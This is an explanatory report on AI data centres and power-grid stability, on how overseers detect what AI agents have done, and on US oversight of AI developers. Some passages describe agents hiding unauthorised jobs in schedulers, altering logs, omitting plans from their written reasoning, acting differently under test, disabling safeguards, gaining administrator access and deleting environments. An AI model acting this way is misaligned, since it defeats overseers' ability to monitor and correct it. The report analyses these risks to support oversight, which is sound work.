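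Utilities can fail to notice an intruder for months. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon remained in the network of a Massachusetts power utility for more than 300 days in 2023 and collected data on its operational technology, according to the Internet Security Alliance's *ISA National Defense Cyber Threat Report*. Even when a utility finds an intruder, this stops a wider attack only if the utility understands what it has found and warns others in time. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an assessment that predates today's AI agents, said that efforts to share such warnings across the industry were in their infancy and that security measures were unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker.

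Specialists in industrial security tend to worry less about a swarm of AI agents than about people who use AI. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told the Financial Times that the situation is not as bad as people like to imagine but worse than most realise, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*. Like many in his field, he thinks catastrophic scenarios distract from the attacks that states and criminals already carry out with AI. Such attackers could cause a larger blackout than Ukraine's in 2015 by attacking a few utilities with the same poorly protected equipment, rather than a hundred sites. Agents could make an attack of that size easy to coordinate long before they could keep 100 million people without power for a week.

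## How data centres can disturb the grid

Power cuts usually start when generators or lines fail. A grid also goes out of balance when customers suddenly stop drawing power, because the generators keep producing it. Data centres are now large enough to cause an imbalance in two ways. Many of them can switch to back-up power at the same moment, or a site that trains AI models can make its demand rise and fall very quickly. Both can happen without an attacker and without an AI system doing anything its owners didn't intend.

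### The Virginia event of 22 July 2026

Northern Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. Dominion Energy is the local utility, and PJM, which operates the largest grid in the United States, balances supply and demand there. PJM gives this sequence of events, based on Dominion's preliminary findings:

1. At 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure caused a fault on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic protection took the line out of service, as it should.
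2. Data centres reacted to the disturbance by switching to back-up power, and demand fell by 2,970 MW.
3. With much less power flowing through the local network, its voltage rose.
4. The high voltage caused more data centres to switch, which removed another 1,099 MW.
5. PJM instructed power stations to reduce their output and used other equipment to lower the voltage. Its area control error was back within limits after nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC's standards allow.

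There was no blackout. Ting Labs, a company with 1.4 million power sensors, detected the change in frequency across the whole Eastern Interconnection. The strongest effects lasted about two minutes, and the largest voltage swings stayed mostly within Virginia and Maryland.

The second drop in demand matters most for premise 4, that a disturbance spreads, because the first drop caused it. The ratio of the second drop to the first, $r$ in the cascade formula, was 1,099/2,970, or about 0.37. If each later round had shrunk by the same ratio, the total would have been about 4,700 MW. The disconnections stopped after the second round, perhaps because the remaining sites could tolerate the higher voltage.

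The two drops add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM's total demand fell by only 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. PJM does not explain the difference. Some sites probably returned to grid power before others had left it, since some back-up systems switch back almost immediately. Other customers' demand may also have been rising, as it was a weekday morning. Estimates of the total still vary. Early reports put it at around 3,000 MW, while PJM (2026) put it at nearly 3,900 MW in November.

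### Why so many sites disconnected together

A smaller event in the same area two years earlier helps explain the behaviour. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line on 10 July 2024. Equipment at both ends of the line automatically tried to reconnect it, a common practice because many faults are temporary. This one was permanent, so the line suffered six faults in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each fault within 66 milliseconds, but each time the voltage nearby fell to 25–40% of normal.

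About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid without the utility's equipment disconnecting any of it. At many sites, a control switched to back-up power after counting a set number of voltage dips, typically three within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW left the grid at that point. It stayed off for hours because this type of control keeps a site on back-up power until someone reconnects it manually.

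Other sites had no such counter, and their response depended on their back-up equipment. Battery systems usually return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers, while systems that combine a flywheel with a diesel engine typically need a person to switch the load back. A grid operator who knows only how much power each site uses therefore can't predict how much demand will disappear, or for how long.

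In *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation, Bauer (2025) counts about 60 data-centre connections at 25 to 30 substations. The largest individual loss was 85 MW, which the grid could easily have absorbed. The total was large because so many sites reacted to the same dips.

People disagree about whether the data centres did anything wrong. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said after the 2026 event that they were too sensitive and disconnected too early. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong, because an unnecessary switch to batteries does a site almost no harm, while staying on a bad supply could crash its servers. But companies copied the same designs from campus to campus, and nobody coordinated the settings with the utilities'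 practice of reconnecting faulty lines. Both views are reasonable, since a setting that suits one building can be too sensitive for a region with many such buildings.

ESIG, an association of grid engineers, compares the problem to the 2003 North American blackout, when many generators disconnected because of protection settings that were each sensible in isolation.

Owens, who runs an information service on energy and AI, lists four similar events in Ireland in which data centres reduced their demand after faults on the transmission network.

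| Date | Place | Demand lost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2022 | Ireland | 74 MW |
| 13 December 2022 | Ireland | 204 MW |
| 10 July 2024 | Virginia | About 1,500 MW |
| 26 January 2025 | Ireland | 321 MW |
| 17 February 2025 | Virginia | About 1,500 MW |
| 8 May 2025 | Ireland | 387 MW |
| 22 July 2026 | Virginia | About 3,800 MW |

The largest Irish loss was a tenth the size of the latest one in Virginia. But Ireland's grid is much smaller, so the Irish loss was probably a larger share of total demand.

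McLaughlin reports for Reuters that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has identified at least 26 events since 2023 in which data centres or cryptocurrency mines abruptly disconnected. An earlier Texas event, in December 2022, cut demand by nearly 1,700 MW and forced 112 MW of generation to shut down, so a loss of demand can also shut down power stations. This event is weaker evidence about data centres than its size suggests. Owens puts the total loss at about 1,560 MW, of which ten large electronic loads accounted for only about 162 MW and oil and gas facilities for about 420 MW.

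### How far frequency rises

In 2024, the loss of about 1,500 MW took the frequency from 60 Hz to a peak of 60.047 Hz. If the rise is proportional to the lost demand, the loss of 3,779 MW in 2026 should have produced a peak of

$$60 + 0.047 \times \frac{3{,}779}{1{,}500} \approx 60.12\ \text{Hz}.$$

PJM, Ting Labs and Henry all describe a spike in frequency in 2026, but none gives its size in hertz, so their accounts can't confirm the estimate. The recovery times are at least consistent with it, since frequency settled in about four minutes in 2024 and took close to ten in 2026.

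The estimate is rough because a grid's response is not always proportional to the loss. Governors usually don't respond to very small frequency deviations, so they may have done little in 2024. At 60.12 Hz, a governor with the typical 5% setting would reduce its generator's output by 4% of capacity, which would keep the true peak below the estimate. But generators already at their minimum output can't go lower. The amount of spinning mass also varies with the time of day, because different power stations are running.

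The timing of the loss also matters. In 2024, most of the lost demand, 1,260 MW, dropped off at the third voltage dip. If that loss alone caused the frequency peak, the same calculation for 2026 gives 60.14 Hz. But the 2026 loss came in two waves, and the generators may have started to respond before the second.

Applying the 2024 ratio to another grid would be a much worse mistake. According to Owens, faults near a large industrial site in Texas repeatedly caused losses of 400 to 700 MW between 2020 and 2023, and frequency rose as high as 60.11 Hz. That is a rise of at least 0.16 Hz per 1,000 MW, about five times the ratio in the Eastern Interconnection, because the Texas grid is much smaller.

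A peak of 60.12 Hz is only 0.2% above normal. In Virginia, the rise in voltage was arguably more serious because it set off the second wave of disconnections. In 2024, voltage there had reached 107% of normal, and operators had to switch off capacitor banks, which raise voltage, to bring it down. Because voltage is local, losing the same 3,779 MW of load across a dozen states would have raised frequency by about as much, but probably would not have raised voltage enough to cause a second wave.

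### Demand that swings during AI training

AI training can disturb the grid even when no site disconnects. The processors in a training cluster work in step, repeatedly calculating and then exchanging their results. Calculating takes much more power than exchanging results, so the cluster's demand rises and falls with each cycle.

ESIG warns that such swings in demand can set off oscillations on the grid that damage equipment, disconnect generators and customers, and start cascading outages. Generators in one region can oscillate slightly against those in another, somewhat like weights joined by springs, and each oscillation often takes between one and ten seconds. A training cycle can take about as long. If demand rises and falls in time with the generators' oscillation, each swing in demand makes the oscillation larger.

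In the simplest model of such a system, a swing in demand at frequency $f$ produces an effect proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1-(f/f_0)^2\right)^2 + \left(2\zeta f/f_0\right)^2}},$$

where $f_0$ is the natural frequency and $\zeta$ measures how quickly oscillations die away. With $\zeta = 0.05$, the expression equals 10 when $f = f_0$ and 0.33 when $f$ is twice $f_0$. A swing of 100 MW at the natural frequency would therefore have about the same effect as one of 3,000 MW at twice that frequency. A real grid has many natural frequencies and is harder to predict, but the rhythm of a training job can clearly matter as much as its size.

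Developers can smooth the demand. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) compares solutions in software, in the processors and in the building. Software can give the processors extra calculations to do in the quiet phases, which wastes electricity. The processors can limit how fast their consumption changes. Batteries can absorb the swings without wasting much electricity, but companies have to buy and install them. Choukse and colleagues favour a combination.

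### Whether an AI system could cause such an event

The recorded disconnections came from protection settings, not from decisions by AI systems, and the outcome did not depend on whether the servers were training an AI model or storing photographs. NERC traced the 2024 event to the data centres' own protective equipment. McLaughlin reported on the day of the 2026 event that, according to Dominion, the data centres' control systems had moved them to back-up power. Ting Labs notes that there is no public sign of malicious activity in that event.

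An AI system that controlled a job scheduler could also reduce demand by stopping the computing work. At the upper end of Meier and colleagues' range, a site loses half its load when a training job stops. A 1.5 GW site would then shed 750 MW, half the loss of July 2024. To match the loss of July 2026, the system would have to stop work almost simultaneously at about five such sites, or at about 25 sites of 500 MW that each lost 30%. The sites would also need to be close together to raise the local voltage as much.

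One company's scheduler could perhaps cover several sites, but the companies in a region like Northern Virginia use separate ones, so an intruder would have to break into many of them. An accident could more easily affect many companies at once if they used similar AI software to save money. If each company's agent pauses training when electricity becomes expensive, and they all react to the same price, a large amount of demand could disappear within seconds, even though each agent did what its owner wanted. Demand could also jump if they all resumed work together. This would repeat the mistake with the protection settings, where a sensible design became a problem for the region because many companies copied it. This has not happened on this scale, and a random delay of a few minutes at each site would largely prevent it.

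Researchers studied attacks that manipulate electricity demand before data centres became so large. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker switching many hijacked internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and heaters, at the same time, and found that this could destabilise the grid's frequency, overload lines and start cascading failures. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) simulated similar attacks on a model of a large North American grid that included its protective equipment. The attacks could split the grid or force it to disconnect some customers, but in most cases the protective equipment prevented a system-wide blackout.

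The second study is more realistic, and its result is consistent with what happened in July 2026, when the grid absorbed a sudden loss of almost 4% of PJM's demand. Neither study settles the question for data centres, which are far fewer, larger and closer together than household appliances. An attacker would need to control fewer systems, but the professionals who run them would be more likely to notice an attack.

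Disturbing the grid by changing the rhythm of training would need less power than doing so by stopping training. An agent trying to make training faster might change the length of each cycle and bring it close to a natural frequency of the grid, without knowing that this mattered. Smoothing the site's power demand guards against this, as long as the agent can't switch the smoothing off. If the smoothing relies on extra calculations, an agent in charge of the training software might remove them because they waste electricity. A battery with its own controller would keep working because it doesn't depend on that software. Sensors that disconnect or slow a site when its demand oscillates would help for the same reason.

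An AI system with access to the back-up power controls could also change the settings that caused the recorded events. These controls are operational technology, and a scheduler normally does not need access to them. A bad setting might have no visible effect until the next fault on a power line, so regular checks by a person are particularly valuable.

### New rules for computational loads

Until 2026, NERC's standards did not apply to data centres as consumers of electricity. NERC now calls the demand from their servers, storage and networking equipment computational load. On 4 May it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The alert contains seven "Essential Actions" for the organisations that plan and run the grid. They should, among other things:

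- find out how each data centre's back-up system behaves, how quickly its demand can change and whether it trains AI models;
- study what happens if many data centres disconnect together;
- review a site again when its use changes significantly, for instance from cryptocurrency mining to AI training;
- install recorders that capture how sites behave during a fault;
- set up direct contact with the people who operate each site.

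The organisations had to report to NERC by 3 August on what they had done. They did not have to carry out the seven actions, as the alert explicitly states, and NERC can't penalise them for failing to. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) nevertheless says that they "must implement" the actions.

FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order issued on 16 July, required NERC to submit enforceable standards by 31 December 2026. FERC also expected rules by then on which data centres must register with NERC, and asked for a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. It cited earlier disturbances and said that voluntary timelines did not provide enough certainty. The order came six days before the largest Virginia event, so it was not a response to that event.

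Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, summarises the three new standards as NERC had drafted them in August:

| Draft standard | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| CLO-001 | Grid companies study each new site before it connects. Owners supply data on how it disconnects, rides through faults and recovers, and update the data at least every 13 months. |
| CLO-002 | Data centres provide operating data, stay reachable by grid operators and follow their instructions. |
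| CLO-003 | Owners of sites and transformers record what happens during disturbances. Site owners set up a process for developing protection settings. |

The drafts would apply to sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100,000 volts or more. An earlier version set the limits at 20 MW and 60,000 volts. The 50 MW threshold could leave a gap, because the data-centre connections that dropped out in July 2024 lost an average of about 25 MW each. Some of those connections may have belonged to the same site and would be counted together, but several smaller sites can still add up to a large loss.

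Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards passed NERC's final ballot in October with the higher threshold. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted a proposal on computational loads to FERC in November. The standards become enforceable only if FERC approves them.

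Even then, the first standards will not require a data centre to stay connected during a fault. PJM's Matthew Wharton said they would leave out minimum requirements for voltage and frequency ride-through, which PJM expects in 2027. Had the first standards been in force in July 2026, they would have given Dominion better information about how its customers would behave, but a data centre could have complied with all of them and still disconnected.

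Some grid operators have moved faster. Texas has had a ride-through rule for large electronic loads since 1 August 2026. PJM asked FERC on 16 November to approve its own requirements for keeping data centres connected. Ireland's grid operators have proposed letting a data centre use its back-up power during a voltage dip, but generally requiring it to restore at least 90% of its earlier demand within half a second of the voltage recovering. A site that relies on manual reconnection could not meet that rule.

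Compliance will cost money and may be impossible for some existing sites. Savalia expects that some sites will need only new settings, while others will need design changes that take years, and some equipment now in use can't ride through a fault. The group preparing NERC's ride-through standard is considering separate deadlines for existing sites. The risk in Northern Virginia could therefore continue for years after the standard takes effect.

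Ride-through rules also do not cover an AI system that pauses training at many sites, because demand would fall without any fault on the grid. Limits on how fast demand may change would be more useful. In its alert, NERC asks grid companies to collect each site's maximum rate of change, and under the Texas rule, sites may not increase their demand too quickly after a disturbance. In summarizing the drafts, Meier mentions no requirement about who or what may control a data centre's computing schedule. NERC's working group on large loads has passed the question of security to a separate group.

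## How an overseer can tell what AI software has done

A grid company can measure how much demand a data centre sheds and how quickly, but its meters can't show whether a battery system, an employee or an AI agent was responsible. The company may need to know the cause to prevent a repeat. Finding the cause of a failure is one of three tasks in overseeing AI software, along with reviewing a system before use and monitoring it in use. The overseer may work for the operator, the developer or a government.

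The evidence an overseer has depends on the task. A reviewer mostly has test results. Someone who monitors a running system can watch its actions, its written reasoning, and how much computing power and electricity it uses. An investigator has to work with whatever evidence survives. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had accidentally erased the agents' early messages.

### What tests can miss

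Rare failures can escape even a realistic test. Suppose an agent takes $n$ independent test actions without a serious error. An error rate of $p$ would produce such a clean result with probability $(1-p)^n$, so at 95% confidence the reviewer can rule out only rates above

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an overseer checks 3,000 actions and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would make about five serious errors a day.

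The formula also assumes that the test resembles real use. In July 2026, Microsoft began installing a fix on the gateway servers that connect people to its email service. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the company's load tests missed a defect in the fix because they used different traffic and mostly ran on machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect was less severe. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble before causing an outage of almost 24 hours in November.

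Reviewers of AI agents have the same problem that Microsoft had when testing ordinary software. In addition, an agent may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. This can hide a danger. It can also exaggerate one, as perhaps happened in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Logs and written reasoning

An action log lists the commands an AI agent sent, when it sent them and which account it used. If the agent shares an engineer's account, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the agent or the engineer deleted a file. An agent with administrator access might also alter the log. The operator can reduce both problems by giving each agent its own account and copying every log entry to a computer where the agent can't change it.

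A complete log may still be too long for anyone to read. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and an automatic monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The monitor would raise about 1,009 alerts a day, of which only nine would be real. The person checking them would read about 111 false alarms for each real one, and might well stop reading closely.

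Many models write out the intermediate steps of their reasoning, which can reveal a plan before the system acts on it. An overseer can have another model read these steps for signs of trouble. OpenAI says this kind of monitor would have given early warning of the Hugging Face breach.

But the written steps are an incomplete record, because a model can leave out considerations that affected its choice. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad plans, it may learn to follow such plans without writing them down. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Therefore, although an alarming passage is a good reason to intervene, reassuring reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Developers also often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so a utility may have to rely on the developer to read the rest.

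### Computing and electricity use

A data centre's scheduling software records which jobs ran on which processors, for how long and under which account. An overseer can compare this record with the work that people approved. An unauthorised copy of a model, or an attempt to retrain one without permission, should appear as a job that nobody ordered. But an agent that controls the scheduler could hide such a job by giving it an ordinary name, and OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to a research cluster in July.

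An electricity meter's readings are harder to falsify because the meter is normally separate from the servers, so an agent could control every server and still be unable to change them. But the meter measures only total consumption. A server with eight AI processors draws roughly 10 kW, which is 0.01% of the demand of a 100 MW site. If the site's demand normally varies by 1%, about 100 unauthorised servers would together draw only as much as that variation. Meter readings can help an overseer confirm that a large training job has started or stopped, but not detect a few agents breaking into another company's network or tell what a model is learning.

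A meter that takes readings more often could reveal more, such as the regular swings in demand that mark a training job. But smoothing these swings to help the grid would also hide them from the overseer. A site with its own power station might not draw its electricity through the utility's meter.

An electricity meter is most useful as a check on other records. If the scheduler lists half the processors as idle while the building draws full power, some computing is missing from the scheduler's records. Utilities can also compare a customer's consumption with the use it has declared. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, has a separate tariff for cryptocurrency mining, and a customer that declared another use can face extra costs if the utility later finds it mining. A similar rule for AI training would give overseers a declaration to compare with electricity use.

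### Approving changes in advance

A review covers only the version that the reviewer tested, but a regulator can also approve some later changes in advance.

In 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. In December 2024, the FDA published final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI.

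In the guidance, the FDA asks for a plan in three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes, and the FDA recommends keeping their number small. The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

For example, the plan for a program that looks for lung tumours on scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a new make of scanner. The manufacturer could release the new version under the plan only if it found at least as many tumours as the old one, with no more false alarms, in a set of images it had never seen. The manufacturer would need a new review to make the program look for heart disease as well, because that would change what the device is for.

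A utility could write a similar plan for the forecasting agent that it reviewed in March:

- **Permitted changes:** new programs for collecting weather data, and retraining on recent electricity demand.
- **Tests:** forecasts for days that the agent has not seen, including a heatwave and a storm, with an average error below 3%.
- **Triggers for a new review:** a different underlying model, wider permissions, or any change to the approval rule or the tests.

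The utility should compare each new version with the one it approved in March. If it instead allowed each version's error to be up to 0.1 percentage points higher than the previous version's, 30 updates could raise the error from 3% to 6%.

It also needs a tested way to restore the approved version. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that Microsoft's normal tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one made months earlier, so engineers had to prepare another update and restart the servers in groups.

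Advance plans suit software whose developer knows what will change. An agent that invents its own tools will propose changes that nobody listed, and sending each one for review would defeat the purpose of the plan. A utility could approve any tool with no access to the control network. That would protect the grid from the tool's commands but not from its bad forecasts. The FDA also relies on manufacturers to run the tests properly, since it doesn't examine each planned update before release.

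### The outages of 12–17 November 2026

In November 2026 a series of failures at large American organisations drew public attention to the third task, finding causes. The organisations included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air-traffic control, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence. The table lists the causes the organisations stated, mainly as reported in IBTimes UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026). A dash means that no stated cause appears in these articles or in the other reports on these events.

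| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and related services, for almost 24 hours | A hidden software defect, exposed by heavy traffic |
| 13 November | FAA | Radar and communications, which stopped departures nationwide for over four hours | Excessive data traffic that overwhelmed old equipment |
| 13 November | Workday | Payroll and personnel software | – |
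| 16 November | United Airlines | Fewer than 150 flights, delayed by a fault that lasted about 30 minutes | – |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some banking transactions | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | NSA | A classified internal network | Routine maintenance |

On 16 November Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said on Fox News that AI had probably caused the outages. He was repeating what someone in the technology industry, whom he did not name, had told him. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) quotes him as saying that organisations install a program that can write code and "self-fixes itself", which sets off a ripple effect in systems that can't keep up with its speed. In the quoted remarks,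 he did not identify a program or a change that it had made. He also called the incidents unrelated. Both claims can be true only if separate AI systems failed at several organisations in the same week.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the NSA's systems failed while it was installing patches for PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and that some systems were "not coming back as expected" after upgrades. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple sources who also attributed the outage to the patches. The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). Researchers using OpenAI's technology had found critical flaws in PHP in October. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around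 the world took websites offline on 21 October because of two such flaws.

### Whether AI acted, contributed or was unrelated

The two officials described different roles for AI. In Mullin's version, an AI system makes the change that causes the failure, as Amazon's coding agent did when it deleted a working environment in December 2025. In Clayton's version, AI helped people find a flaw, and other people then installed a patch that went wrong. In a third group of cases, the failure would have happened in the same way without AI.

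Only the NSA outage has a public, explicit link to AI, as Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) points out. AI mostly affected its timing. A human researcher could have found the same flaw eventually, and the NSA would still have had to patch it. But AI is finding many old flaws in a short period, and Senator Mark Warner argues that the pressure to patch them all at once is straining systems not built for that pace.

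Warner's explanation fits the NSA better than it fits the two largest outages. Microsoft's defect dated from July, three months before the PHP flaws became public. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed it on 12 November: reduced capacity during planned maintenance, a shift of traffic from its Teams service to the email gateways, and the daily peak in North American use. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the others, which then failed too.

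Microsoft's denials of AI involvement vary in scope. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* reports that AI agents did not cause the outage, which would leave open whether an AI assistant helped write the faulty code. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) says that Microsoft's report also ruled out "the use of AI tools". On that evidence, AI was unrelated to the outage, but this is Microsoft's own account and outsiders can't check it against the code's history.

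The FAA's failure began with a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that owns and operates the air-traffic communications network. He was installing a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that he had tried and failed on 21 October, and that the work belonged to a programme covering more than 3,600 routers. Afterwards nobody could agree on what had gone wrong:

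- Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a misconfigured router, which sent data round the network in a loop.
- FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and that the technician, who didn't know this, forced the installation through.
- L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.
- Cisco, which makes one type, said L3Harris had put the other type in unsuitable parts of the network with a certain broadcasting feature switched on.
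- HPE, which makes the other type, said its router performed as L3Harris had configured it.

These accounts overlap, and several could be true together. None of them involves AI.

The causes of the remaining outages are less clear. JPMorgan cited a software bug but didn't explain how it arose. Apple said an update was responsible and there had been no cyberattack, but an AI system could have written the update. According to a Washington Sun report cited by Khaleej Times, the NSA and Wall Street executives privately told members of Congress that fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Reuters could not verify the report, but if it is correct, AI may have contributed to some of the banking trouble too.

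Some politicians thought that so many failures in one week could not be a coincidence. That depends on how common such failures are. If they occur independently at an average of $\lambda$ a week, the probability of seven or more in one week is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{6} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

With $\lambda = 2$ this is about 0.0045, so such a week would happen about once every four years, or once every 230 years with $\lambda = 1$. The choice of $\lambda$ depends on what counts as a failure, and that probably changed during the week. A 30-minute fault at United Airlines would hardly have made international news if millions of people had not just lost their email and their flights.

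Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that there was no indication the events were related, according to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*. The known causes support him for at least three of the events. A defect from July caused the one at Microsoft, a router caused the one at the FAA, and a set of patches caused the one at the NSA.

### Records that could settle the cause

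Most of the records that would distinguish these explanations exist, but they belong to the organisations that had the failures or to their suppliers.

| Question | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person or an AI agent make the change? | Account logs and change approvals | The operator or its contractor |
| Did an AI system write the faulty code? | The history of the code, and requests to the AI tool | The software's maker and the AI company |
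| Did an AI-found flaw prompt the change? | The work order, with its date and reason | The organisation that installed the patch |
| How did the failure spread? | Server and network logs | Microsoft for its email, L3Harris for air traffic |

On the first question, Mullin's claim would need a log that records an AI system changing its own or someone else's software shortly before one of the failures. No such log had become public by early December.

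The FAA case shows that even a government that pays for a service can struggle to obtain its records. On 2 December, Duffy told a Senate committee, "I can't get the logs because they own it", according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports that L3Harris replied that it had provided full access and that FAA officials had been reviewing the logs at its headquarters since 14 November. Both statements could be true if the company let officials read the logs in its offices but did not hand over copies. Investigators without copies can't easily run their own analysis or show the evidence to a rival expert. The FAA paid L3Harris $950 million in the 2026 fiscal year, so it could reasonably have asked for a contract that guaranteed copies.

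Having the records isn't enough either. Microsoft had all of its own data, but it took three hours from the start of the outage to establish that the problem was a shortage of working servers, not a surge in traffic. According to internal memos seen by Reuters and cited by Business Today, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 group chats while the diagnostic information was scattered across several systems. At the FAA, hours passed before an employee helped trace the trouble to El Dorado. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Cisco, in its analysis, blamed L3Harris's slow detection for prolonging the disruption. After a similar failure in 2009, the FAA found that a system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers had also failed.

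Microsoft now plans to have AI agents help its engineers analyse data on the health of its systems. It also wants urgent security fixes to reach its servers worldwide within an hour, whereas an earlier fix took five or six days. Faster patching would give attackers less time to exploit flaws found by AI, but it would give engineers less time to notice a bad patch on a few servers before it reached the rest. The July defect would have escaped notice at either speed, because it took more than three months to cause trouble.

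Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's work and audit the FAA's supervision of it. Bedford's account of the cause is still preliminary. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the FAA may hire another company to help monitor the network.

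## What the US government can and cannot require of AI developers

The FAA had a contract with L3Harris and still argued with it over copies of its logs. An AI developer whose model a utility uses may have no contract with the government for that work, so officials would need either a law or the developer's consent to get anything from it. Even with a law, they would need information about the model, staff who can understand it, and a way to make the developer comply, though it may be in another country or may have published its model for anyone to download.

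### Voluntary testing under the June order

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can create duties for private companies only if some law already lets the president impose them. Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates no duties for AI developers. Its official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary framework:

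1. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building would count. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose these partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

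The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers two days has still taken part. Tech Policy Press reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90. Both the draft and the final order rule out compulsory licensing, although some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". If testers find a serious danger, they can warn the developer, but the order does not let them delay the release.

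The framework applies only to models that a developer plans to release. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face incident came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so OpenAI could have followed the framework in full without showing that model to anyone. The NSA's test measures only skill at cyberattacks, so it would not identify a model that is poor at hacking but makes dangerous mistakes when a utility lets it adjust power stations.

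In older agreements from August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The NIST office responsible is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Access after release is useful for software that keeps changing. But the Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Under the June order, the NSA decides which models matter, and the agencies in charge only have to consult NIST.

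### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with Trump. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), lists the accord's four layers of protection. Companies monitor their models during training and use, partly to stop the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent auditor checks it from outside, and an independent committee of the board oversees both.

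The companies and the White House set dates for these steps on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the controls in place, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

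A company could meet every deadline and still show its auditor very little, because the deadlines cover who does the checking, not what they may see. Anthropic's redactions in METR's review show why auditors' access matters.

Trump described this approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring, and the accord seems to have no legal force. A public promise can still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company that misleads its customers. A company that advertised an independent audit and never held one would risk such a suit. But the FTC would have to prove that the company misled people, and a company that openly abandoned the accord would not have misled anyone.

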